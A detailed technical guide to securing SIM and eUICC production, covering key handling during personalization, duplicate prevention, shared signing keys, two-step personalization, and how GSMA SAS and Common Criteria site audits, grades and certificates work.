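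Data usually has to be decrypted at the personalization machine before it goes into the chip, and GSMA lists personalization as a step that may need readable data. The principle that keys are in the clear only inside an HSM therefore does not hold on the production line unless the chip itself can decrypt what it receives. The machine may briefly hold private keys in its memory. The guidelines favor automatic systems that encrypt and decrypt as they work, because an employee who has to open a readable file can also copy it.

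A thief could copy keys or other data through the operating system, so even a complete log of the personalization software might not show the copy. GSMA therefore asks for a parallel log of attempts to handle data with operating system or database tools. Both logs might miss a device that a thief attached to the machine's internal wiring, and the site would then depend on cameras and inspections of the machine.

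### Preventing duplicates

The system also has to avoid writing the same record to two chips. If the software marks a record as used only after the chip passes its check, and the machine jams between writing and checking, the software may offer the same record to the next chip when it restarts. Marking the record as used before writing it prevents this, but wastes a record whenever a chip fails.

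GSMA lets each site design its own controls but warns against relying on just one, because single controls, such as software that blocks access to the operating system, have proved vulnerable. If production works from files, several controls should limit access to them. If it works from a database, the site should restrict and log every way of changing a record's status. Changing a used record back to unused needs dual control, because whoever does it could make a second copy of a chip.

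Restoring a backup can accidentally have the same effect. Suppose a site makes a backup at noon, produces 2,000 chips in the afternoon and then loses its database. The restored copy lists those 2,000 records as unused. GSMA expects sites to have a procedure for updating the production status after a restore. Exchanging data with another plant creates a similar risk, since each plant may believe the work is its own.

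A site may legitimately reuse the same data, for example to replace a card with a scratched surface. GSMA calls this re-personalization, and two people have to authorize it. Before making the replacement, the site should electrically disable the rejected chip and mark it as a reject. If the chip were not disabled, two working chips would share one identity, and a thief could use the original if they stole it before it was shredded.

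The log should contain two writes for one record, and the destruction records should account for the first chip. Outside the factory, an operator might notice one identity active in two places, but only if someone uses both chips. GSMA permits deliberate duplicates if the operator requests them and they neither break the technical standards nor weaken the wider system. A duplicate in the log is therefore not always a violation, and an auditor would want to see the operator's request.

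### Deletion, logs and administrators

After personalization, the site has little reason to keep an eUICC's private key, because only the chip needs it. GSMA asks sites to delete sensitive data after use and to wipe readable data securely, so that nobody can recover it from the disk. Staff also have to account for temporary files and memory that the operating system has written to disk. Deletion is hard to verify, because a log can show that software erased the production file but can't rule out other copies, such as a forgotten backup that may hold the keys for years.

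The logs should record who did what, when and whether it worked, including attempts to exceed access rights. They cover data generation, personalization, re-personalization, access to sensitive data and the output files for the customer. They must not contain secrets, or reviewers could steal the keys. GSMA suggests reviewing security logs about once a week.

It doesn't set a minimum time for keeping production logs; the contract with the customer is expected to set one. If a contract allowed deletion after a year, a theft discovered in the third year might be impossible to reconstruct, even though the chips could still be in use.

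Administrators are a particular risk because they can often access data that production staff cannot. GSMA allows this access only if it is explicitly authorized and irreversibly logged. Some sites split an administrator's password between two people, but this may ensure only that both are present at login, not for the rest of the session. GSMA therefore asks the site to decide whether dual control applies to the whole session and to check the footage against the log.

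Remote access would let an administrator, or someone with the administrator's password, take keys without entering the building. For interactive work on a data generation server or key management system, GSMA requires the remote room and computer to be as secure as the factory's. The remote site usually needs its own SAS audit. Users need stronger authentication than a password and connect through an intermediate server that controls and logs the session. GSMA allows some exceptions to these rules for subscription management sites but not for eUICC factories.

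An outside attacker would first have to get through the firewall. The guidelines suggest that any change to its settings should either require dual control or immediately alert someone independent. They also suggest monthly vulnerability scans and one or two penetration tests a year. Sites should fix critical flaws within about 7 days on systems that face outside networks and within about 30 days on internal secure networks. A critical flaw could therefore remain for about a month on an internal network that handles private keys, with the firewall as the main protection.

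### Using one signing key at several sites

A manufacturer can use the same EUM signing key at several factories if GSMA has agreed in advance and each site has the right SAS certification. One nominated site controls the key, and every transfer must start there and be recorded.

The nominated site encrypts the signing key with a second key, the wrapping key. The wrapping key needs the same level of protection as the signing key, since anyone with the wrapping key and the encrypted file can recover the signing key. Only the receiving site's HSM should be able to decrypt the file. That site should not be able to export the signing key or encrypt it again under a different wrapping key, or it could pass the signing key on without the nominated site's knowledge. GSMA prefers technical limits to procedures here, but accepts control by several people where technical limits are not feasible.

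If auditors find that a key has moved without enough protection, GSMA may treat it as compromised even if there is no evidence of theft. The manufacturer would then need a new certificate. GSMA's certificate policy also forbids the issuer from certifying a key whose private half is "shared". GSMA doesn't define "shared" in the policy, but it presumably means shared between separate companies, since FS.18 explicitly provides for one company using a key at several sites.

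When sites share a signing key, a chip's certificate no longer shows which site generated its data. The manufacturer must therefore be able to trace each EID to its original site. If each site has its own key, the certificate and records of when each site used its key are usually enough. With a shared key, the manufacturer needs a separate register that links every EID to a site, and must keep it at an audited site for at least as long as the certificate is valid. That can be a long time. GSMA told Security Explorations that it based the validity of EUM certificates on the life of the devices.

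Suppose a manufacturer has factories in Spain and India and learns that someone copied production data in Spain. With a reliable register, it can list the affected chips, but GSMA's policy doesn't provide for revoking their certificates individually because of the potential number of chips. The policy instead allows revocation of the EUM certificate, which would also affect the Indian chips if both factories share a key.

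GSMA recommends that each site have its own certificate. Newer technical rules let a manufacturer issue subordinate certificates under its main one, so it can give each factory a separate signing key without asking the GSMA issuer again. If a key leaked from a factory in Spain, the GSMA issuer or the manufacturer could revoke that factory's certificates and leave the others valid. A shared key is convenient when work moves between factories, but separate keys seem clearly safer.

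### Two-step personalization

In the process described so far, the chip receives its identity key inside an accredited factory. This became difficult when companies began to build SIMs into larger chips, such as a phone's main processor. The processor's maker may not supply the SIM software, and the final credentials may not be ready when the processor leaves the wafer plant. By the time they are ready, the processor may be on a circuit board in a phone factory that has no SAS certificate.

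GSMA added two-step personalization to FS.18 in June 2019 for these integrated eUICCs. The first editor named for that version worked at Qualcomm, which makes phone processors. Version 9.0, whose editor worked at Kigen, extended the process to all types of eUICC in October 2022. GSMA says it aims to support products whose two steps may happen at different times and under different companies. This can apply to a separate eUICC as easily as to one inside a processor.

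| | First step (Perso_SC) | Second step (Perso_UICC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the chip receives | Unique hardware credentials | The SIM software's own credentials |
| Accredited site's control | Physical and logical | Logical, and possibly remote |
| Limit on use | Once in the chip's life | Once for each set of data |
| Main protection | Secure building, staff and equipment | Secure channel into the chip |

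First, an accredited site generates the hardware credentials, and GSMA expects the site to use a FIPS 140-2 level 3 HSM. If the credentials come from another facility, the two sites need a secure way to exchange them. Once the chip has its credentials, it can travel through ordinary factories and warehouses.

In the second step, another accredited site generates the final credentials in an HSM of the same standard. The site contacts the chip, and the two authenticate each other. In one common method, each responds to a random number from the other, much as a SIM responds to a network. The chip uses its hardware credentials for this. They then set up an encrypted channel for the final credentials. The phone factory relays the messages but can't read them.

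The chip and the site must authenticate each other. The chip checks the site so that an impostor can't load false credentials, and the site checks the chip so that no one can use a software imitation to obtain real credentials in readable form. The channel must also prevent replay, so that someone who records a session can't resend the messages to load old data. The chip must store the credentials only in predetermined secure locations and protect them from later disclosure or change.

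A thief who copies a chip's hardware credentials in the first step can pose as the chip in the second, connect before it does and receive a genuine identity. When the real chip connects later, the loading site should refuse it because the site already has a record for those credentials. Staff at the phone factory would see one unexplained failure and might dismiss it as a faulty part. The loading site could log such refusals separately and investigate them.

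No refusal will occur if the real chip never connects. Chips that fail a test or are scrapped are therefore useful to a thief, since nobody expects them to connect. The first site could reduce this risk by promptly sending the second a list of scrapped chips. The second site would then refuse those identities, and an attempt to use one would be good evidence of a leak.

Recorded traffic is another possible weakness. GSMA requires mutual authentication, confidentiality and replay protection for the channel. For remote management of an HSM, it also requires forward secrecy, so a key stolen later can't decrypt an old recording. Version 9.1 doesn't list forward secrecy among the requirements for two-step personalization. If a design lacks it, someone who recorded a session at the phone factory and later obtained the chip's hardware credentials might be able to recover its identity key, and the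 recording would leave no trace at the accredited sites.

Two-step personalization can be safer on the production line, because a machine there may never handle the identity key in readable form. But it relies more on the chip, whose hardware has to keep its first credentials secret for months in places no SAS auditor has visited, and whose loading software has to work correctly. GSMA expects these functions to meet requirements equivalent to those in a Common Criteria protection profile for security chips. SAS-UP auditors don't test the product, so the companies have to show them evidence that someone else has tested it.

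Each company also has to show that the two steps are secure together. This could be difficult if the chip maker won't disclose its design to the company that loads the credentials. GSMA accepts legal obligations along with cryptographic evidence as proof that a company loads credentials only into authentic chips from an accredited site. A contract can make the chip maker liable for a false list of chips, but the loading site can't use the contract to tell a real chip from an imitation.

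## Passing and renewing a GSMA site audit

Before GSMA accredits a factory, two auditors normally spend about four days there checking its controls. GSMA's FS.05 (version 10.0, 2023) describes the procedure. Certificates from 2025 and 2026 give version numbers for the security standard and the requirements but not for FS.05, so a customer can't tell from a certificate which edition the auditors followed.

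### Applying for an audit

The factory completes an application form, signs GSMA's standard agreement and pays the audit fee in advance. If it applies three months before its preferred dates, GSMA tries to schedule the audit within four weeks of those dates. With one month's notice, the audit may be eight weeks away from them. The factory is responsible for having a certificate in time for any contract that depends on one.

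On the form, the factory chooses which of four activities the audit should cover: data generation, personalization, management of PKI certificates, and packaging. The choice affects the length of the visit. A factory that makes ordinary SIMs normally needs eight person-days of auditing (four days for the two auditors), whether or not it also generates the data. A factory that makes eUICCs and generates their data needs ten person-days, because the auditors also examine how it processes data for subscription management. A site that only generates data needs five person-days for SIMs or seven for eUICCs. Very small or large sites may need less or more time.

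A narrow scope gives the factory less to prepare, but its customers may have to check several certificates. The certificate for STMicroelectronics' plant at Rousset in France, GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) UICC Production (UP)* (2025), covers only the personalization of wafers. The plant does not carry out the other three activities, so the data it writes into the chips must come from another site, which the certificate does not identify.

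### Factories that depend on other sites

Companies often manage the servers and firewalls of several factories from one place. GSMA calls the factory that receives the certificate the primary site. A site that provides services to the factory but has no certificate of its own is a supporting site, and it normally has a separate audit and report. The factory's certificate names the supporting site, and GSMA may withdraw that certificate if the supporting site's certification lapses. If one audit and one report cover both sites, GSMA calls the second one a secondary site.

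A site's certificate can expire later than the certification of a supporting site it depends on. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Thales DIS Deutschland GmbH. Ditzingen Germany 0626* (2024) was valid to June 2026, but it depended on a supporting site whose certification ran only to February 2026. If the supporting site had failed to renew, a customer who had checked only the June date could have trusted the factory for four months too long.

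A supporting site can also be on another continent. GSMA's 2025 certificate for IDEMIA's card factory at Flintbek in Germany lists a cybersecurity operations center in Manila. Depending on what access the Manila staff have, a thief might be able to bribe one of them instead of entering the factory.

A company with many factories can ask the auditors to examine a shared system centrally. The audit of each factory then checks only that the factory has deployed the system properly. This avoids repetition, but a fault missed in the central audit could affect every factory that uses the system. The central approval must be renewed every two years, and the certificates of all those factories depend on it.

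### Preparing for the visit

The auditors work in English and expect English copies of the main documents, such as security policies, key management procedures and the records used to reconcile stock. Without these copies, the auditors may be unable to assess a control, or may recommend longer audits in future at the factory's expense.

If the factory generates data, the auditors usually test this by acting as a mobile operator. They begin discussing the test with the factory about four weeks before the visit and exchange transport keys with it two weeks later. In the final week, they send two input files. The factory processes the first as it would for a customer and returns the output file. It must not process the second beforehand, because the auditors may ask to watch that during the visit. The auditors also review the logs for the first file.

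The exercise lets auditors follow an order from start to finish without seeing a real subscriber's keys. But the factory chooses the customer setup, and GSMA asks for one that is typical or that the factory recommends, so if one operator insists on receiving unencrypted files, the exercise would probably not include that arrangement. The auditors also don't try to break into the system, and the factory doesn't make chips from the test files.

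### The visit

On the first day of GSMA's sample agenda, the auditors hear a presentation from the company and review its security documents and networks. The second day covers computer systems, keys and data processing. On the third day, the auditors examine production and personnel and start inspecting the building. On the last day, they finish the building inspection, review the risk assessment and the internal audits, and present their result. For each part of the audit, they normally question the responsible staff in a meeting room and then go to see the controls in use.

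GSMA wants evidence of what it calls compliance, consistency and confidence. If two people must count each batch, for example, the factory needs a written procedure that satisfies FS.18 for compliance. For consistency, the auditors ask production staff how they count and watch them do it. For confidence, the auditors might choose a batch from several weeks earlier and check whether two people signed for the count and both appear in the camera footage.

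A poor result on any of the three makes the grade non-compliant. GSMA treats new or untested controls as a sign of poor compliance, so a factory can't rely on procedures it wrote the week before the audit. GSMA's guidelines suggest four to six weeks of continuous operation as evidence for a full audit.

The auditors can check only a sample of the records, and FS.05 doesn't set a sample size. Suppose a factory made 1,000 batches and staff skipped the second count on 10 of them. Auditors who picked 20 batches at random would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If staff had skipped the count on 100 batches, the chance would be about 88%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding frequent lapses than rare ones, even though a single lapse may be enough for a thief.

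The factory also agrees the audit dates with the auditors in advance and normally has a provisional agenda at least a week before they travel. FS.05 does not mention unannounced visits. Staff who normally break the rules can follow them for a four-day audit, so records from earlier weeks are often better evidence than what the auditors see on the production line.

### Grades and repairs

The auditors write their report during the visit and normally hand it over after the closing meeting. The model report has 54 subsections under ten headings, and each subsection that applies gets one of three grades.

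| Grade | What the auditors found | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C (compliant) | The factory meets the standard to an acceptable level | None, though the auditors may suggest improvements |
| C- (substantially compliant) | The factory only just meets the standard | The auditors expect improvement by the next audit |
| NC (non-compliant) | The factory does not meet the standard | No certificate until the factory fixes the problem |

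GSMA doesn't average the grades, so a single non-compliant grade (NC) blocks the certificate. Strong physical security can't make up for poor key management, which seems right because a thief who can copy the keys doesn't need to break in. However, a site graded C- throughout receives the same certificate as one graded C throughout, and only the audit report shows the difference.

The factory has three months to fix an NC. Depending on the problem, the auditors either return to the site or review evidence from their own offices. GSMA estimates the work of an off-site review in units:

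units = 1 + minor items + 4 × major items

A minor item is, for example, a small correction to a document or a new control that a simple photograph can show. A major item is a significant change to a process or to several linked controls. Up to three units are free, so a factory with two minor items pays nothing extra. One minor and one major item make six units, which cost half a day's fee for each auditor. More than six units cost a full day's fee for each auditor.

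Off-site review saves the auditors a trip but gives them weaker evidence. A photograph can show that the factory has fitted a new lock, but not that staff use it, and the auditors may not see it in use until the next renewal.

### The decision and the appeal

The auditors decide whether the factory passes. GSMA had a separate certification body until 2018. GSMA staff now check that the auditors followed the procedure and that the report is good enough, and issue the certificate within 15 business days of a successful audit.

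A factory can appeal against the decision or the length of the certificate within 20 business days of the audit. Two auditors from the companies that work for the sister scheme hear the appeal. According to certificates from 2025 and 2026, FML and ChaseWaterford audited SIM factories, while NCC Group and SRC audited subscription management sites, so an appeal by one of those SIM factories would go to NCC Group and SRC. The appeal auditors read the report and talk to both sides but should not need to visit the site, so they would have to judge a dispute about a door or alarm from descriptions.

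The people deciding the appeal try to rule within another 20 business days, and their decision is final. GSMA pays for the appeal if they change the certification decision, and otherwise the factory pays. FS.05 doesn't pause the three months allowed for repairs during an appeal. An appeal that used all 40 business days would take about eight weeks, so a factory that waited for the result before starting repairs might have only five weeks left.

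### How long a certificate lasts

A first full certificate normally lasts one year and a renewal two years. The auditors can choose a shorter period if the factory is planning major changes, relies heavily on very new systems or has repeatedly failed to maintain its controls. They can also give two years to a new factory that does exceptionally well. A site without a valid certificate gets one lasting at least seven months, so that the next audit is more likely to assess normal operation than recent repairs.

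A factory can have its renewal audit up to three months before its certificate expires. If it passes before the expiry date, the new certificate's period begins when the old one ends. Subscription management certificates follow a similar pattern. The certificate for Valid's site near Madrid was due to expire in June 2024, according to GSMA's public list of April 2024. The next one, GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Valid Soluciones Tecnologicas SAU Madrid Spain 0626 2* (2024), ran to June 2026, and the current one runs to June 2028.

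Leaving the audit until the last month before the certificate expires is risky. If the auditors find a non-conformity, the certificate may expire before the site can fix it, and customers may have to stop ordering.

### New factories and provisional certification

A new factory has no live production for auditors to inspect until it wins orders, which may be hard to do without a certificate. It can either wait until it has enough production for a full audit or apply for provisional certification, which involves two audits.

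The first audit, called a dry audit, takes four days and happens before live production starts. All the systems and controls must be ready, and the factory should already have processed at least one batch of a realistic size. At a mass-production plant, GSMA expects that batch to contain thousands of chips, since a few hundred would not test the counting and tracking properly. The auditors examine every control but can't sample records of live production. If the factory passes, it gets a provisional certificate valid for nine months.

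The second audit, called a wet audit, takes two days and covers the controls in operation. The factory must first have been in continuous live production for at least six weeks. If it can't show this within the nine months, GSMA withdraws the provisional certificate. A factory that wins its first order eight months after passing the dry audit would therefore be too late.

The key that signs eUICC certificates presents a similar problem. A GSMA issuer certifies the key only after auditors approve the controls around it, but the auditors can't watch the factory use a GSMA certificate it doesn't have yet. They therefore first grade the factory "GSMA PKI Ready", which allows it to apply for a live GSMA certificate. After another successful audit, its status can change to "GSMA PKI Live".

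Between those audits, the factory can sign real eUICCs under the GSMA certificate before auditors have seen it do so. If it has used only test certificates, this period should normally last no more than about nine months, because its Ready status expires with its provisional certification. If it already signs chips under another authority's certificates, Ready status can last as long as its full certification, which may be two years. The second case is less worrying because the auditors have at least seen the factory handle a live signing key.

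### A calendar and a budget

Here is a possible calendar for an invented factory in Asia that makes ordinary SIMs and generates their data.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| January 4, 2027 | The factory applies for an audit in early April |
| March 8 | It starts discussing the test files with the auditors |
| April 5–8 | The dry audit finds two minor non-compliances |
| May 7 | The auditors accept the repairs, and the factory gets a provisional certificate to February 2028 |
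| June 1 | Live production starts |
| October 4–5 | The factory passes the wet audit and gets a full certificate to October 2028 |
| August 2028 | It passes the renewal audit and gets a certificate from October 2028 to October 2030 |
| August 2030 | The auditors return for the next renewal |

The expiry date of October 2028 is uncertain because two passages of GSMA's FS.05 conflict. Under one, full certification runs from the successful dry audit, and under the other, it runs from the end of the first wet audit. If it runs from the dry audit, the certificate would expire in May 2028, only seven months after the wet audit. GSMA probably intends the later date. According to the history in FS.05, GSMA lengthened the certification period in 2015 for factories leaving provisional status, and in its budgeting guide for SAS-SM it counts the year from the wet audit. A new factory should still ask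 GSMA to confirm the date before signing long contracts.

The cost is easiest to estimate from the SAS-SM guide, which has worked examples. For audits from January 2024, GSMA charges its members €12,600 for a two-day wet audit, which is three days at €4,200 a day for the pair of auditors because travel counts as one day. SAS-UP is slightly cheaper, and GSMA's *SAS UP Costs Guidance* (2023) sets a daily charge of €3,800 for members and €4,300 for others.

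If SAS-UP also charges for two auditors together and adds a travel day, a member would pay about €19,000 for the dry audit, €11,400 for the wet audit and €19,000 for the first renewal. The SAS-SM guide lists the auditors' average expenses in Asia as €9,000 a visit, plus or minus 25%. With these expenses, the three visits would total roughly €76,000, or €82,000 at the SAS-SM rate. That covers certification from May 2027 to October 2030, at about €22,000 to €24,000 a year. The building, the HSMs and the security staff are extra and probably cost far more.

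A site that performs badly pays much more. In one of GSMA's SAS-SM examples, an invented site in Europe has problems at each of its first four scheduled audits. During its first 44 months, it needs seven visits and pays €126,250 in fees. Its first full certificate expires in month 25, but it doesn't finish fixing its problems until month 30. Losing customers during those five months could easily cost it more than the fees. The auditors later limit its certificate to one year because it repeatedly fails to maintain its controls.

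### Between audits

A certified factory must notify GSMA of any major change it plans. If GSMA thinks it necessary, the factory must also host another audit within three months. Major changes include selling the site, moving or enlarging a secure room, and redesigning a secure network. GSMA also expects to hear if the factory replaces dual control with single control, drops a count of sensitive assets, or runs vulnerability scans less often. The factory doesn't normally have to report a new firewall with the same rules, or a new layout for its machines if the cameras cover them equally well.

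If the factory has certification for managing PKI certificates, it must also report three kinds of event:

- the revocation of a live EUM certificate, even one from another authority
- the transfer or copying of a GSMA signing key to a new place, key management system or HSM
- any security incident connected with the management of EUM keys or certificates

FS.05 has no similar rule for other incidents. If someone steals a file of Ki values from a plant that makes only ordinary SIMs, the plant should, under FS.18, notify outside parties that might be affected, such as the operator. But neither this duty nor the examples in FS.05 clearly include telling GSMA. The plant's contract may require it to tell GSMA. If not, GSMA could keep the plant on its public list for months without knowing about the theft.

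GSMA also relies on the factory to report its own changes. Suppose the factory in the calendar stops using a second person for counts in November 2028 and doesn't report it. In May 2030, three months before the renewal audit, it goes back to two people. If it keeps footage for only the suggested 90 days, the auditors will see only two-person counts in the footage. They may find single signatures in the batch records from August 2029 to May 2030, if the factory has kept 12 months of records and nobody has added a second signature. There may be no evidence for the first nine months of one-person counts.

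Someone might still discover the change through an internal audit, a report from an employee or a pattern of missing chips. But the factory's managers made the change, so they may not want to investigate it. Unannounced visits and keeping more of the footage until the next audit would each make the change much harder to hide.

### Remote and hybrid audits

Under its pandemic rules, GSMA extended some expiring certificates by six months without a visit. The auditors requested information, the factory presented it by video, and the auditors reviewed it and asked questions. Each assessment took about six hours per auditor, so two auditors would spend about 12 hours, compared with 64 hours on a standard audit if they worked eight hours a day. The auditors could refuse the extension until the factory had fixed a problem, but they had to rely on what the factory showed them.

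GSMA said at the time that it didn't plan to make the variations permanent. But its *SAS Remote Auditing and Certification Policy* (2023) still provided for remote audits, hybrid audits (partly by video and partly on site) and temporary extensions. FS.05 also allows an extension for a factory that is making major changes shortly before its renewal, because the factory may otherwise have too little evidence that its new controls work. However, the extension delays the visit while the factory's controls are changing and mistakes are more likely.

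In April 2024, by a count of GSMA's public list, 17 of the 67 SIM factories had certification based on a remote audit or a temporary extension. The list used the same footnote for both, so a reader couldn't tell whether the auditors had carried out a full remote audit or spent about six hours on an extension.

Certificates from 2025 and 2026 still record remote audits, at least for subscription management. Monty UK Global, which runs eSIM servers in London, had a remote main audit for its 2025 certificate, GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Monty UK Global Ltd. London UK 0226* (2025). The audit for its 2026 certificate was also mainly remote, because of travel and entry restrictions, but auditors visited the London data center to check physical security, key management and some network controls. The 2026 certificate also lists a site in Beirut that monitors the network and has remote access, but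 records no visit there.

Invigo, which has eSIM servers in Cyprus, also relies on staff in Lebanon. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Invigo Offshore SAL Beirut Lebanon 0925* (2024) records that auditors assessed the company's Beirut site remotely because of the situation in the Middle East. For Invigo's 2025 certificate in Cyprus, the auditors again assessed the operations center near Beirut remotely and could not fully audit some of its controls. According to a note, they marked these controls "within the requirement sections", presumably of the audit report. Customers therefore can't tell from the certificate whether the controls that were not fully audited concern, for example, a fence or the handling of keys.

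Auditors can examine a server's settings by video more easily than they can examine a production line. The 2025 certificates for wafer personalization at Rousset and at Ardentec's plant in Singapore have no notes about remote auditing.

### Reading a certificate and the public list

The last four digits of the main certificate number give the expiry date, so Rousset's certificate, SS-RT-UP-0627, runs to June 2027. A customer should also check the version of FS.18, because two factories can be on the list at the same time after passing audits against different requirements. In June 2025, Rousset had a certificate under version 11.1, while Flintbek's was still valid under version 10.0.

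Some certificates depend on others. Valid's subscription management certificate lists Amazon's cloud regions in Ohio and Paris but refers to Amazon's certificate for their expiry date. According to GSMA's budgeting guide, cloud regions renew every year, so Amazon's certification has to be renewed more than once before Valid's expires in June 2028. Auditors visit only some of the data centers in a region. In GSMA's worked example, they visit 9 of 30 for the first audit and 5 each year after that.

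GSMA can withdraw a certificate before its printed expiry date, so customers should check the public list as well as any copy a supplier sends them. But the list has less detail than the certificate. In April 2024, GSMA listed Beijing Watchdata with full certification to generate SIM data and provisional certification for eUICC data, with only one expiry date, January 2026. A provisional certificate lasts nine months, so the eUICC part must have expired earlier unless the company passed a wet audit. Invigo's 2025 certificate gives the expiry date of the provisional part separately.

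The list can also include the year of a site's first certification. GSMA's *First Certified Date on SAS Certified Sites List* (2024) defines this as the year the site first gained full or provisional certification for any activity in that scheme. A factory first certified in 2010 for packaging SIM cards would still have 2010 beside its name even if it only started generating eUICC keys last year.

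## Auditing a site under Common Criteria

GSMA's auditors visit a factory to check whether it can make SIMs securely. A Common Criteria laboratory usually visits because a particular product passes through the factory, where someone could weaken it or steal its secrets. Most of the laboratory's work is on the product itself, but it also examines the factories under ALC, the life-cycle class of requirements. If a factory fails, the product can be denied its certificate.

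### From the product to the factory

A product's maker chooses an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, and can add stricter requirements to it. Four parts of ALC matter most to a personalization site.

| Part of ALC | What evaluators check | A failure it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration management (ALC_CMC, ALC_CMS) | The maker can identify every version of every part and control changes | A factory loads old software with a known flaw |
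| Development security (ALC_DVS) | Sites protect the design and the product from theft and tampering | An employee copies source code or a file of keys |
| Delivery (ALC_DEL) | The finished product reaches the user unaltered | A courier swaps genuine chips for doctored ones |
| Life-cycle definition (ALC_LCD) | The stages from design to delivery fit together | Two sites each think the other has erased the test keys |

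The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (MSSR), a European document, defines a developer in version 3.1 (2023) as any site that helps to make the product before its delivery, including wafer and assembly plants. A factory can therefore be a development site even if nobody there writes software.

Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), a guidance document that BSI edited, classifies transport between the maker's sites as part of development security and transport of the finished product to the user as part of delivery. The same shipment of chips to a personalization plant can therefore fall under either, depending on whether the plant is part of the evaluated production process or a customer. If it is a customer, the evaluators have no reason to visit it.

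### ALC_DVS.1 and ALC_DVS.2

Under ALC_DVS.1, the maker documents the measures that protect the design and the product at each site, and evaluators check that staff follow them. ALC_DVS.2 also requires the maker to explain why the measures are strong enough. For example, if a site has a vault with an alarm, evaluators under ALC_DVS.1 check that the vault and alarm match the documents and that staff use them. Under ALC_DVS.2, the maker must also show why a capable thief could not empty the vault before the guards arrive.

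GSMA's template for eUICC software starts from EAL4, which includes only ALC_DVS.1, so the template adds ALC_DVS.2. The German card maker Giesecke+Devrient (2025) likewise added ALC_DVS.2 to EAL5 for its smart card software office in Beijing.

Smart card and eUICC templates require ALC_DVS.2 because they also require AVA_VAN.5, resistance to highly capable attackers. Such an attacker could steal the chip's design from a badly protected office and use it to break the chip. Laboratories give an attack points for the time, skill, equipment and secret knowledge it needs. As an invented example, suppose a chip passes if every known attack scores at least 30 points. The easiest attack scores 33, including 6 because it requires the secret circuit design. If the design leaks, that attack scores 27 and the unchanged chip should fail.

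ANSSI's *Visite de l'environnement de développement* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency's rules for site visits, ties the points a product's evaluation gives for secret knowledge to how well the maker protects that knowledge. Unusually, if a site can't fix a problem in time and the problem affects only the confidentiality of product development, ANSSI lets the maker accept zero points for secret knowledge instead. The chip then has to withstand attackers who already have its design. This seems reasonable for circuit diagrams but would not work for keys, because a good chip can remain secure after its design leaks but not after its private key does.

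International recognition of these findings is limited. According to BSI, the worldwide recognition arrangement covers certificates only up to EAL2, apart from some shared product templates and procedures for fixing flaws. Development security is first required at EAL3, so a country outside Europe that recognizes an eUICC certificate under this arrangement doesn't generally have to accept what the evaluators found at the factories. The European agreement, SOG-IS, covers certificates up to EAL4, and higher for certain types of product.

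### Minimum requirements for a site

The Common Criteria evaluation method specifies what evaluators must examine at a site but not how secure the site has to be. Each evaluator has to decide what is acceptable, so one laboratory might approve a fence that another would reject. European certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers wrote the MSSR to set a common minimum level of site security for products that need AVA_VAN.5.

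Each control in version 3.1 has an objective, the policies needed to achieve it and a set of expected security measures. The objective is mandatory if the control applies. A site may change or omit a measure if it can show the evaluator that it still achieves the required level of security. This is much like GSMA's approach in FS.18 and has the same drawback for customers.

The controls fall into nine groups, and the last, on compliance, is only informative. Smartflex, a Singapore company that packages chips, used an older 2017 version of the MSSR for its site. The measures in Smartflex's *Site Security Target* (2021) illustrate the other eight groups.

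| Group in version 3.1 | A related measure at Smartflex |
| --- | --- |
| Asset management | A list of assets includes chips, client data, test programs and rejects |
| Human resources | Staff sign confidentiality agreements and have security training every year |
| Physical and environmental security | The site has guards, cameras and up to three levels of access |
| Communications and operations | The production network has no internet access |
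| Access to information systems | Each user has a personal account with a password |
| Buying, developing and maintaining systems | Staff install security patches and update virus protection |
| Security incidents | Managers review incidents at an annual meeting |
| Business continuity | The site backs up sensitive data and security logs |

Version 3.1 has about 15 pages on access to information systems and about one on security incidents. The requirements are generic because they have to suit a software office as well as a wafer plant. A site that handles keys may need more than the minimum, and the evaluator has to look for extra requirements in the product's security target, the document that defines what the product must protect. Their structure follows ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, but a site with an ISO 27001 certificate can still fail the audit.

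For larger devices with protective casings, such as HSMs, evaluators should visit the sites where the maker develops the device, does final assembly or first loads keys, and any others that the product's template names. They don't have to visit every factory that makes a component.

The European Union has its own edition of the MSSR for EUCC, its certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The previous edition, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was based on version 3.0 of the Joint Interpretation Library's document. Version 2 replaced it in December 2025. According to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, the EU adopted version 2 by amending the regulation behind EUCC. The clearest change is in legal status, since the Joint Interpretation Library had issued its version 3.1 for "trial use".

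Version 3.1 and the EU edition have the same purpose. ENISA's web page for the EU edition, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), does not list changes to individual controls, so a site that prepared with version 3.1 should compare the two texts before an audit. ENISA also recommends a checklist for sites to fill in, but it matched the checklist to a draft of version 2, so a site should also check it against the final text.

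### How a visit works

Under ANSSI's rules, a steering committee for the evaluation decides which sites need a visit. The laboratory studies the documents first and arranges the visit only if nothing else would prevent a pass. If the laboratory uses the MSSR, the site fills in its part of a checklist in advance. The committee receives the program at least one month before the visit, so the visit is no more likely to surprise the site than a GSMA audit is. ANSSI can send an official, but only to observe.

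The evaluators interview staff, check records and watch demonstrations. They write a remark if a control meets the requirements but could be better, and a non-conformity if it doesn't meet them. A remark doesn't prevent a pass, but the site must resolve any non-conformity before it can pass. The site proposes corrections and deadlines, and the laboratory decides what evidence it needs, such as a new procedure, an invoice or another visit.

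When evaluators return, they reconsider their earlier remarks. A remark can become a non-conformity because attackers' methods have improved, even if the site has changed nothing. Remarks have much the same role as GSMA's C- grade.

### Using one audit for several products

A company with ten products that pass through the same six sites would need 60 site audits if no evaluation reused earlier audits. It can avoid this by getting certificates for the sites or by letting other laboratories reuse the audit reports.

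To get a site certificate, a site first writes a site security target. This document sets out the addresses and activities in scope, the threats, the security objectives, the ALC requirements and the strength of the attackers the site expects to resist. There may be no product to examine yet, so evaluators look at procedures. For example, they check that the site has a process for labeling products correctly. They can also use evidence from earlier products.

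According to BSI's rules for applicants, *Anforderungen an Antragsteller zur IT-Sicherheitszertifizierung von Produkten, Schutzprofilen und Standorten* (2018), the site operator usually requests certification. BSI can refuse it for reasons of public interest, including Germany's security policy, and these reasons can concern a particular manufacturer. A refusal might therefore be unrelated to the site's physical security or procedures.

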